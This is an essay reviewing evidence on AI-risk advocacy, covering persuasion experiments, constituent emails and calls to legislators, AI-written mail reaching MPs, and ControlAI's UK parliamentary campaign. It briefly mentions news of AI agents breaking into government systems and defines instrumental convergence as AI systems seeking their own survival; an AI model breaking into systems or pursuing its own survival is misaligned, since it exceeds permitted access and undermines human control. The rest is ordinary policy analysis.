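Kalla and Broockman explain this pattern by the other information voters have. In a general election, most people decide by party label, and by the last weeks they have heard the main arguments from the news. Ballot measures have no party label. AI risk currently looks more like a ballot measure, since politicians in both parties have proposed restrictions and many voters have heard few of the arguments. This gives advocates some reason to have their conversations now. If the parties take opposite sides before the 2028 election, the same conversations may achieve much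 less, and some of the earlier gains may fade.

These experiments also measured which side people took. Wiblin complains that people already agree about AI but don't give it much weight. A conversation could change someone's answer to a survey question without making AI a higher priority for her.

### Friends instead of strangers

Most people who talk about AI risk will talk to people they know. Experiments on friends are harder to run, because a random selection of a volunteer's contacts will include people who aren't her friends. Schein, Vafa and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Turnout*, avoided this problem by using Outvote, a phone app for reminding friends to vote. Users chose which friends to message, and the app then randomly skipped about one in 20 of them. The experiment ran from August 2018 until the midterm elections that November, with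 195,118 eligible friends.

Messages that an app's users sent to their friends raised the friends' voter turnout by an estimated 8.3 percentage points. The margin of error was wide, from 1.2 to 15.3 points, but mass texts and emails from campaigns typically add less than one point. Almost all the users sent the app's standard wording or something very close to it, so the sender probably mattered more than the wording.

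Conversations about AI may not have the same effect, for two reasons. The friends only had to do something most of them already approved of, once, by a fixed date. Also, only 29% of the friends whom the app did not skip the first time received a message, mainly because users made long lists and stopped partway down.

Green and McClellan (2020), in *Turnout Nation*, tested a more demanding method in the 2019 municipal elections. They recruited 43 "captains" in four states and randomly split each captain's list of friends, relatives and neighbours in half. The captains contacted one half, often several times and by live conversation. The campaign agency Blue State quotes their conclusion that earlier friend-to-friend efforts tended to disappoint because volunteers did not follow through, and that the captain model can work when supervisors make sure captains contact everyone on their lists.

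Messages can also have a small effect on people other than their recipients. Before Florida's August 2020 primary, campaigners texted people who had already voted and asked them to remind three friends to vote. Zucker (2021), in *Early voter vote tripling and follow-up variants in the 2020 Florida primary*, found that the texts raised turnout among recipients' housemates from the same party by 0.95 percentage points. The effect on housemates from other parties was significantly smaller, which suggests that recipients were selective about whom they reminded.

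### Changing minds about AI risk

Several recent experiments test arguments about AI directly. The largest, reported in Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain across three online studies. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, a modest change after a minute or two of reading. People still worried more about present harms, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracted from them. They did not follow up with participants, so the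 effect may not have lasted.

A longer text had less consistent effects. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to different reading packets, one of which contained extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. The 97 people who read that packet had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society afterwards and less faith in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about humans losing control of AI, the belief advocates most want to change, was inconclusive. The researchers compared these readers' answers before and after reading, so some of the change could come from participants guessing what the study was about.

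Live discussion may be more persuasive, at least for newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event where Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk and then answered objections from Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

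This was not a randomised experiment. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the speaker helped to write the study, and people answered the second survey just after hearing him. The result is a reasonable guide to how curious people respond to an hour of argument, but a poor one for casual conversations with relatives.

An experiment on economic policy views bears on whether to raise AI openly or slip it into other conversations. Velez (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single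 open conversation shifted it by 0.36, equivalent to 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. Openness seems to have helped a great deal, but Velez points out that chatbots can't make people sit through a persuasive conversation. Campaigners can't either, and in Miami they found fewer than a third of their voters at the door.

None of these experiments measured how a one-on-one conversation about AI risk affects someone months later. A volunteer group could measure this by copying the Miami design, talking to half the voters about AI and the other half about recycling.

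### When conversation spreads and when it dies out

A persuasive conversation reaches only one person unless the listener repeats it to others. The number of people having these conversations grows only if each of them recruits, on average, more than one other person to do the same. That depends heavily on how long people keep having them.

Suppose 1,000 people each talk to four new people a month about AI. One listener in four becomes concerned, so each talker convinces one person a month, and 40% of those people start talking to others. Half of all talkers give up each month, so the average talker lasts two months and produces 0.8 new ones. The number of talkers falls by a tenth every month, leaving about 280 after a year.

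If only a third of talkers gave up each month, the average talker would last three months and produce 1.2 new ones, and there would be about 2,170 talkers after a year. The number would also grow, to about 3,140, if half still gave up each month but 60% of convinced listeners became talkers.

These numbers are invented, and the Outvote experiment suggests they may be too optimistic. If people intend to have four conversations a month but manage 29% of them, the original 1,000 talkers dwindle to about three within a year. Friends also tend to know the same people, so there are fewer new listeners to reach as the chain grows.

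A chain that dies out can still be worth starting. In the first example, the original 1,000 talkers eventually grow to 5,000, and together they convince 10,000 people. How much this matters depends on whether those people are still concerned when a bill comes up for a vote. A monthly meeting that keeps existing volunteers talking may be a better use of an organiser's time than a drive to find new ones, particularly if someone asks at each meeting whether last month's conversations took place.

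### Settled experts and bad first impressions

Some critics think advocates are talking to the wrong people. In *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, Ruthenis (2025) argues that persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, especially on the first attempt. A failed attempt teaches the listener the arguments, which makes the next attempt harder. Ruthenis concludes that further attempts to persuade AI researchers, American policymakers and people who argue about AI online have almost no value, because those who were open to the case have already accepted it. Ruthenis thinks advocates should turn to the general public instead, but with care, because someone who first encounters the idea through a small protest may dismiss it as coming from "those crazy fringe protestors" and stop listening.

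Several readers disputed the claim about experts. One replied that machine learning researchers revise their views all the time, and that sceptics have good reason to wait because current demonstrations of misbehaviour differ in important ways from the dangers they are meant to illustrate. Another thought that advocates should find out why particular researchers are unconcerned before deciding that they can't be persuaded.

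The evidence on experts is mixed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI and randomly gave each of them one of four articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news story. None of the articles produced a statistically significant change of view. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or roughly 20 per article, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate effect. At Harvard, none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them. This fits Ruthenis's view, but the sample is very small.

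Field also found that 63% of the experts either had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, and it is central to the case for worrying. Many experts therefore haven't heard the argument properly, let alone rejected it. Ruthenis wrote in early 2025 that even lower-level politicians were useless to talk to. That claim has held up less well, because by autumn 2026 Republican senators were proposing their own AI restrictions.

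A PauseAI organiser objected more sharply to the warning about first impressions, saying there was no evidence that small protests put people off and that large protests grow out of small ones. When Ruthenis asked for evidence that small protests help, the organiser admitted there was no good dataset but remained confident. Another PauseAI volunteer said that when campaigners hand out leaflets, the most suspicious passers-by are those who think the campaigners are in favour of AI. According to the volunteer, between a quarter and a half of people are open to the idea of extinction or have already heard of it, and the rest listen more closely to talk of unemployment, military uses or deepfakes. That fits the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), in which messages about near-term harms did better. Ruthenis welcomed the volunteer's account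 as the kind of information that had been missing. However, it comes from a committed campaigner and covers only people who were willing to stop.

The Miami experiment is weak evidence that one bad impression can fade. Broockman and Kalla showed voters in both groups a television advertisement attacking laws like the county's. Support for such laws fell immediately but had recovered by the three-month survey. A bad first encounter with AI risk may wear off too. But most of those voters probably already had some opinion about transgender people, and a first impression of an unfamiliar idea could last longer.

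Campaigners do not control most people's first impressions of AI. One reader of Ruthenis's essay described workers whose bosses buy them a chatbot subscription, raise their targets by 40% and blame them when the tool fails. These workers intensely dislike AI, but anyone who tells them how quickly it is improving sounds like their boss. It is probably better to ask them how work is going before mentioning superintelligence.

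## Messages from constituents to their representatives

A conversation about AI may have to pass through several people before a legislator hears of it. An email goes directly to the legislator's office, where staff decide how much of it the legislator sees. A website can cut the time it takes to send an email to a minute or two.

### How an office handles a message

The woman in Ohio who supports the SAFE AI Act might use an advocacy group's website. She enters her address, the site finds her representative, and she sends him a letter the group has already written. It arrives in a correspondence management system, the database where his office keeps its mail. An intern or junior staffer checks that she lives in the district, records the subject and groups her letter with any identical ones. She then gets the office's standard reply on AI, or waits while someone writes one. Form messages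 like hers make up between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the messages congressional offices receive.

A representative may never see a constituent's letter. Many offices give the representative a mail report, which lists how many people wrote about each subject and sometimes which side they took. The letter may therefore reach the representative only as part of a count, or not at all. Offices differ in how often they produce these reports and what they include.

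Staffers can count a letter more easily if it asks for a vote on a named bill. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay reviewing the evidence on such campaigns, points out that ControlAI's form letter expresses general concern about existential risk. A staffer can file that letter under "AI", but the member can't tell from it how the constituent wants them to vote on any bill.

Ward (2025), who runs the House's digital service, told a House subcommittee in *The Future of Constituent Engagement* that each office looks for trends by hand and only in its own mail. If 20 people write about AI to each of the 435 representatives, each office sees only 20 of the 8,700 messages. Ward wants a shared store of constituent data. An aide whose boss was asked to co-sponsor a bill could then see immediately that 500 constituents had written about it. Building the store would take several years.

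In Britain, MPs' staff distinguish casework (helping someone with a problem such as housing) from campaigning on policy. mySociety's *New report* (2025) analysed 5,400 messages sent through its WriteToThem website in the third quarter of 2025. Most messages to MPs were campaigning, on subjects such as Gaza, climate policy and digital ID. These came disproportionately from less deprived areas, so an MP who judged local opinion by her inbox would give too much weight to better-off constituents. mySociety warns that its users may not be typical of everyone who writes to their representatives.

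MPs tend to be slow to answer campaigning mail. Lilly argues in *Casework Crisis* (2026) that rising casework is stopping MPs from doing the rest of their job. Even before the recent increase, many policy letters got no substantive reply. In 2018 and 2019, Bischof and colleagues recruited students to write to their own MPs with their genuine views on Brexit, student finance and immigration. *When Legislators Do Not Differentiate* found that MPs treated constituents who agreed with them no better than those who didn't. Only 46% of the MPs sent a substantive reply, and 63% sent a holding reply, according to PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now*.

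An MP can also forward a constituent's concern to a minister. Ministers and civil servants spend a lot of time answering such letters. Watts (2026) reports in *The correspondence system is adrift from its purpose* that the government received 181,927 letters from MPs and peers in 2025. A constituent who asks her MP to put a particular question to a minister gives the MP's office a specific task, and may get an answer from the department responsible.

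### What the contact tools have produced

ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers a three-step tool for emailing, writing to or calling a representative, and estimates that this takes one to three minutes. ControlAI asks people to do this because, it says, most politicians do not know that AI could cause human extinction. It also says that every message makes "a massive difference", though no one could know that.

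The same page directs people with five minutes a week to Microcommit, which gives its users small tasks, such as sending a message to a legislator. Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI, built the service. The group's *Our impact* reports more than 1,500 users, 8,500 requests reviewed and 140,000 messages to lawmakers. The message total includes messages sent through ControlAI, so it can't be used to calculate how many each Microcommit user sent. If a "request" is one weekly task, the average user has reviewed fewer than six. That would be low for a service meant to be used every week, although many users may have joined recently.

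These figures count what volunteers did, but don't show whether any legislator changed position. For Britain, lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, report that ControlAI's subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, and that these alone led an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign its campaign statement. The statement recognises the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. That is roughly 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, or 33 to 67 hours of volunteers' time at two minutes an email.

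The estimate is very weak, though it would represent a good return if it were reliable. lgonza and the co-author do not explain where the figure of five to ten came from. Someone had to judge why each politician signed, and a politician might sign after receiving six emails, reading a newspaper story and talking to a colleague. Some signers might have agreed if ControlAI had simply asked them. The estimate could also be too low, since emails may have persuaded some offices to accept one of the staff briefings that produced most of the campaign's 125 signatures. The co-authors declare a conflict of interest. Some ControlAI staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

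Even an accurate average would not reliably predict the effect of the next 10,000 emails. The most sympathetic politicians probably signed first, so later signatures may take more emails. But the campaign has barely used its mailing list, which has more than 200,000 subscribers. About a quarter of them are British, so the next 10,000 emails would amount to one for every five British subscribers.

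Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a British climate law, used letter-writing on a larger scale. From 2005 it got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008. However, signing such a motion commits an MP to very little. The campaign also had support from the rock star Thom Yorke and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, so nobody can tell how many of the signatures came from the letters.

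### Experiments on legislators' votes

Two experiments give much better evidence because the researchers randomly chose which legislators constituents would contact. The political communication researcher Daniel Bergan ran the first in New Hampshire and published it in 2009. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, legislators in the contacted group received an average of about three emails in favour of a bill and were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for it.

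A New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails came from one constituent in a thousand. A member of the US House of Representatives has around 760,000 constituents and would need about 760 emails to hear from the same share.

The second experiment took place in Michigan in 2011, when a coalition was campaigning for a law requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Bergan and Rick Cole randomly assigned state legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 phone calls from constituents, or none (Bergan 2015). A consulting firm called people in the chosen districts, read them a short description of the bill and asked whether they would urge their legislator to support it. If they agreed, the firm connected them directly to the legislator's office. It spread the calls evenly over two weeks.

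Legislators in the groups that received calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. The design is strong because the researchers used recorded votes instead of asking legislators what had influenced them. The calls had about the same effect on Republicans and Democrats, and on members in safe and competitive districts.

More calls did not lead to more votes. The legislators assigned 65 calls responded slightly less than the others, though the difference could easily be chance. Michigan has only 148 legislators, so an experiment that divides them into four groups can't detect small differences. If 22 calls achieve as much as 65, organisers should spread their calls across more legislators. With 1,430 calls, a campaign could make 65 to each of 22 legislators and expect to gain fewer than three votes, or make 22 to each of 65 legislators and expect to gain almost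 eight.

Bergan suggests that a few calls were enough because state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues. He expects a smaller effect when an issue is well known and the parties have taken sides. The bullying bill got little press coverage, and party positions on it were unclear. AI bills in many state legislatures may still be like that, but federal AI bills are less so after a year of almost constant news coverage of AI.

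Members of Congress also get far more mail. In 2013, each typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week, and *Writing Your Representatives* puts the current figure at perhaps 3,000, with some doubt about the source. At that rate, twenty-two calls over two weeks would be about one contact in 270.

The essay uses the two experiments to estimate how many messages it would take to change the result of a vote. Its model starts from smaller effects than the experiments found, then multiplies the effect per message by the number of legislators and by the chance that a shift in votes would reverse the outcome. The median estimate for Michigan is 17,000 messages. The model scales this up by population for Congress and doubles it because Congress gets more attention, giving a median of 2.2 million messages, with a 90% range of 810,000 to 17 million. Because the expected effect is a little higher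 than the median suggests, 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the result of a vote in Congress.

On this model, the 140,000 messages that Torchbearer Community counts would have had about a 7% chance of reversing one vote if all of them had gone to Congress about the same bill. They didn't, so the real chance was much lower. The model also assumes that each message is equally useful, at least in campaigns of ordinary size, whereas in Michigan the effect seemed to level off by the 22nd call. The doubling for Congress is a guess. The essay acknowledges these limits and describes its conclusions as weakly to moderately held. The figures are useful mainly for showing that a message to a state legislator is likely to achieve far more than one to Congress. According to the essay, even $58 million, the model's median cost of changing a vote in Congress, might be worth paying for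 a good federal AI law.

It is also unclear why the calls worked. They may have given legislators new information about local opinion. If so, a good poll should work too, and campaigners could do without volunteer callers. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, ran two field experiments that make this look doubtful. They invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard of their own constituents' opinions, drawn from a large survey. Despite repeated efforts to reach them, only 11% opened it in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who opened it were no better at judging what their constituents thought.

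A legislator may need to know who will be angry with him more than what the average voter thinks. A call shows him that at least one voter is following the bill and may remember how the legislator votes. If this is right, AI safety groups shouldn't expect much from sending offices another poll in which most people favour regulation.

### Why cheap messages lose weight

Under the signalling model, leaders learn more from an action that takes some effort. Email and online forms have removed most of that effort for both constituents and the groups that organise them. Cluverius (2017) points out in *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* that it now costs about the same to generate 10,000 emails as 100. A legislator who receives 10,000 therefore learns that some group has a long mailing list, but little about how much the senders care.

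Cluverius argues that legislators now judge messages by whether they trust the source. To test this, he surveyed state legislators about how they would respond to different volumes of mail. More messages made them respond less favourably on issues with little attention, but made no difference on issues that already had a lot. One plausible reason is that legislators suspect an interest group is behind a sudden flood of mail about an obscure bill.

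This can be true even though constituents' calls in Michigan increased support for a little-known bill. Cluverius varied the number of messages, while the main Michigan result came from comparing some calls with none, and the largest group of calls did no better than the smallest. Legislators or staff who spoke to a caller in Michigan could also tell that the caller was a real person. Cluverius's evidence is weaker in one respect, because how legislators say they would react in a survey may differ from how they vote. Still, it suggests that the number of messages sent is a poor measure of an AI safety group's campaign. A few dozen emails from known local people may do more for an obscure state AI bill than several thousand identical ones.

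Software can also invent senders. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million public comments on its plan to change the rules on net neutrality, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. An organised campaign against net neutrality generated more than eight million of them, and one college student who supported net neutrality used a script to submit another seven million. Officials noticed this easily because only 6% of the comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total.

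Language models can give every message different wording. In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether legislators would notice that a model had written the messages they received. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. They had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, health care and taxes. They then trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on those letters and had it write new ones. They sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators.

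Legislators answered emails written by GPT-3 almost as often as those written by humans, with a gap of only two percentage points. The response rates were virtually the same for emails about gun control and health care, but GPT-3's were about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. Some of its emails contained obvious errors, such as one that began with a writer called Rebecca Johnson introducing herself as a single father.

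A reply doesn't show that the letter influenced anyone, and offices send plenty of replies without reading closely. But the experiment shows that six years ago, with a model far worse than today's, offices usually could not tell whether a model had written a letter, or did not check. Kreps and Kriner expected legislators to respond by giving less weight to the volume of mail and more to polls and town meetings. That would also make genuine letters count for less.

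### AI-written mail in 2025 and 2026

In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) describes 18 months in a British MP's office that spent more and more of its time on campaign emails. Constituents sent these in less than a minute by clicking a button or pasting in a block of text, but the office needed hours to answer them, even in bulk. Davey reports that respondents to this year's survey of MPs' staff estimated that email had doubled in a year. One staffer thought that half of the emails reaching the office contained AI-written text.

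The people who made these estimates are under a lot of strain, only partly because of AI. In the survey, 64% of staff said they had difficulty meeting the demands of the job on time, but PoliticsHome's *MPs' Staff Report Record Levels Of Psychological Distress From Their Jobs* attributes much of the pressure to complicated casework, which one organiser of the survey traces partly to funding cuts at advice centres. The increase in messages had also not reached every part of the system by the end of 2025. Watts's figure for letters from MPs and peers to the government that year was lower than the 206,515 they sent in 2023.

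Some of the mail may not come from constituents. In a Commons exchange in November 2025, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah complained of spam from lobbyists and of Russian and Chinese bots, according to Westminster Brief's *Technology*. Messages that an advocacy group sends from real people arrive in the same inbox and may look much the same.

Offices have responded by taking longer to reply and by using AI themselves. Davey's office sent everyone an automatic reply that set a longer deadline for answering mass campaign emails. Mike Reader, a Labour MP who gets more than 500 emails a week, explains in PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP* that his office has given an AI tool his policies and "red lines" to draft replies, which a person checks and edits. Davey thinks MPs should use AI more, particularly to answer mass campaigns. That would save time for casework, but campaigners' emails would get even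 less human attention.

The evidence on Congress covers who uses AI tools more than how much mail has increased. Ward told the House subcommittee in December 2025 that advocacy campaigns aimed at Congress were already using generative AI. The newsletter Keeping Pace says advocacy groups have begun using AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks unattended, for constituent outreach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that congressional staff were using AI for jobs that included sorting constituents' mail, and that both chambers had approved chatbots for official work. The subcommittee's chair, Stephanie Bice, said that every House office would be able to get Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026, according to the Committee on House Administration's *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026).

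AI sorting could help a constituent who writes a careful letter. If software can pick out a nurse's account of how an AI system affected her patients, her letter may reach someone who handles health policy. The software could just as easily add her letter to a tally, faster than an intern would. The outcome depends on what each office sets the software to look for.

### Form emails, personal letters, calls and visits

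Advice on which kind of message to send relies heavily on a 2011 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that works with congressional offices. The foundation asked senior staff how much influence different kinds of contact had on an undecided member of Congress. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, staff ranked visits from constituents first, then individual messages, then lobbyists, then form messages, though most said form messages had some influence. They rated letters, emails and calls about equally, with calls slightly lower.

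Everyone who supplied this evidence has something to gain from the answer. Staff work for elected politicians and would look bad if they said that lobbyists mattered more than voters. The foundation would find it awkward to report that the offices it works with ignore their mail. According to the essay, lobbyists said that policymakers listen to them more than to constituents, a claim that helps them sell their services. The survey is also 15 years old, so it predates chatbots that can write fluent personal letters.

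Still, the ranking of personal letters above form letters is believable, because it doesn't flatter anyone much and fits what Cluverius found about volume. It is less clear whether a personal letter is worth the extra time. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that it takes about ten times as long as a form letter, so it would need more than ten times the influence to be a better use of time. No experiment has measured how much more influence a personal letter has. The New Hampshire emails, which were probably form letters according to the essay, seemed to work well.

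For AI safety, form emails make sense when a vote is close and the office only needs to count who is for and against. A volunteer with half an hour could write about how AI has affected her work or her town, name the bill and ask a question that a stock reply wouldn't answer. She should say where she lives, since Kreps and Kriner advise staff to be suspicious of letters without local details. Chatbots can invent local details too, so including them will help less over time.

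Calls have better experimental support than their place in the survey suggests. The Michigan callers had agreed to call only moments earlier, and they said little more than their names and that they wanted the legislator to support the bill. An organiser can easily copy this method in a state legislature. Voice-generating AI may eventually make calls as suspect as emails, and offices may then trust only people they already know or can meet. Few constituents can visit a district office in any week, because each visit takes up a staffer's time as well as the constituent's, but the staffer can at least tell that the visitor is a real person.

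## Meeting lawmakers in person

Some campaigners ask to meet legislators instead of writing to them. The best-documented attempt in AI safety is ControlAI's, which began in Britain in December 2024, when its staff had no contacts in Parliament.

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* divides the strategy into two parts. Campaigners first design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. ControlAI's policies include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. Campaigners then explain the danger to everyone involved in democratic decisions, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a position. ControlAI invites people in any country to follow the plan independently.

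The plan assumes that politicians have failed to act mainly because nobody has told them about the danger. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, argues that countries will make the sacrifices needed to stop superintelligence only if their leaders understand the risk deeply. If enough governments understood it, they could pass national bans and enforce an international one with inspections and sanctions. If PauseAI is right that politicians who understand the risk may still refuse to slow down, briefings are necessary but will not be enough.

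### From a cold email to a debate

lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes a campaign that takes each politician through five steps. ControlAI first emails an MP it has no connection with. If she agrees to a briefing, an adviser meets her and explains why experts fear that AI could cause human extinction. The adviser then asks her to sign a campaign statement. Once she has signed, ControlAI encourages her to speak publicly about the risk, and finally to act in Parliament, for example by applying for a debate or tabling an amendment.

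*Cheat sheet*, a guide for advocates meeting lawmakers, passes on lessons from more than 140 ControlAI briefings. It advises them to admit when they don't know something, give every audience the same message, and have an action ready to suggest when a politician asks what she can do. It also recommends asking for introductions to colleagues, which could make those colleagues easier to approach.

The statement is fairly mild. It notes that Nobel laureates and AI company bosses have called extinction from AI a global priority, and says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. It asks the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". That promise was in Labour's 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking her own government to keep a promise she had campaigned on, though it was unusual for her to sign a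 statement that used the word "extinction".

### The British record

By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff worked on British parliamentary advocacy, and they had held more than 160 meetings.

lgonza also reports that 48.5% of the politicians ControlAI briefed became supporters. But 48.5% of 160 is only about 78, which leaves 47 of the 125 signatures to explain. The rate excludes politicians who supported the cause before their meeting, and those who signed by email or before the meeting began. Most of the other 47 probably belong to these groups, including the five to ten whose signatures lgonza attributes to constituents' emails.

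The figure of 78 is rough. Some of the 160 meetings may have been with existing supporters, and ControlAI also briefed the Prime Minister's staff, who could not sign. But "160+" may be an undercount. Andrea wrote in March that ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers altogether, more than 100 of them in Canada and Germany. That leaves at most about 180 in Britain by then, and 48.5% of 180 is still only 87.

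ControlAI's earlier success rates were lower. In its pilot, which lasted less than three months, slightly more than one in three of the lawmakers it briefed gave their support. *cheat sheet* also gives one in three, for 140 or more briefings. A third of 140 is about 47 supporters, and the next 20 meetings could not have added the 31 more needed to reach 78. Some politicians may have signed months after their briefing, or the 140 may have included briefings in other countries. The change from one in three to one in two is therefore poor evidence that the briefings became more persuasive.

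It is also unclear how much difference a briefing makes. ControlAI began by contacting every British lawmaker, and those who agreed to meet were probably more open to the argument than those who ignored the email. Some might have signed without a meeting, as dozens of others apparently did. The 93 signatories at Westminster are just under 7% of its roughly 1,400 members. The post by lgonza gives 8.9%, apparently because it counts signatories from every legislature but divides by the membership of Westminster alone.

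Still, this is a lot of signatures for four person-years of work, and the method seems to work in Canada too. One employee there met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings followed. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* now has more than 30 Canadian supporters.

### What the signatories did next

Far fewer politicians have reached the last two steps. lgonza counts 20 public statements about extinction risk that came from the briefings. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, for example if an AI system seemed likely to cause mass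 deaths. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

The government does not want this power. The Cabinet Office told the BBC in September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the BBC judged such a law unlikely as a result. The objection has some force if superintelligence is built abroad, but less if a dangerous system is running in a British data centre.

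On 8 September, Sobel went further and introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in support. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that their letter, which ControlAI published, also asked him to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. A ban is a much bigger request than the original statement made. The people who signed the letter may not be the same people who signed the statement, but the letter suggests that many of the earlier signatories meant what they had signed.

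The government said the bill was not the right approach. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the necessary data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer who trains a model on unlicensed material, but that is different from a ban on training.

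Sobel had introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to make the case for a new law. Such bills rarely pass without government support. The bill was due for its second reading in the Commons on 13 November, but MPs seem not to have reached it. Six days later, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, according to Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

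Two parliamentary committees have added to the pressure. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation and a single AI regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Sobel chairs that committee, so its report is not entirely separate from his campaign. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of a "power to stop" among ten gaps in Britain's AI rules. Sobel does not sit on that committee.

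By the end of November, the government was more alarmed but had not accepted either of Sobel's proposals. Burnham said nations must agree that humans will always retain control of AI, announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office also said the government would pass the cybersecurity bill. Its summary of the bill covers data centres, fines and the reporting of attacks, but no power to shut down AI.

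ControlAI plausibly deserves a good deal of credit for NC12 and the September letter, but its influence on Burnham is much harder to judge. He based his warning on conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and gave it after months of news about AI agents breaking into government systems. Sobel's role also suggests that the number of signatures is a poor measure of a campaign's success. He drafted the amendment, introduced the bill and chairs one of the committees. One MP who works hard on an issue may achieve more than dozens who only sign, so ControlAI's staff might do better to spend time with its keenest supporters than to look for a 126th.

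### The comparison with earlier campaigns

To judge whether 125 signatures was impressive, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Six of the eight recruited members of Parliament, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign recruited local councillors, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters. The last column below divides each total by the campaign's length and by lgonza's estimate of how many people worked on Parliament.

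| Campaign | Supporters in Parliament | Time taken | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (superintelligence) | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 1 year | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
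| Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

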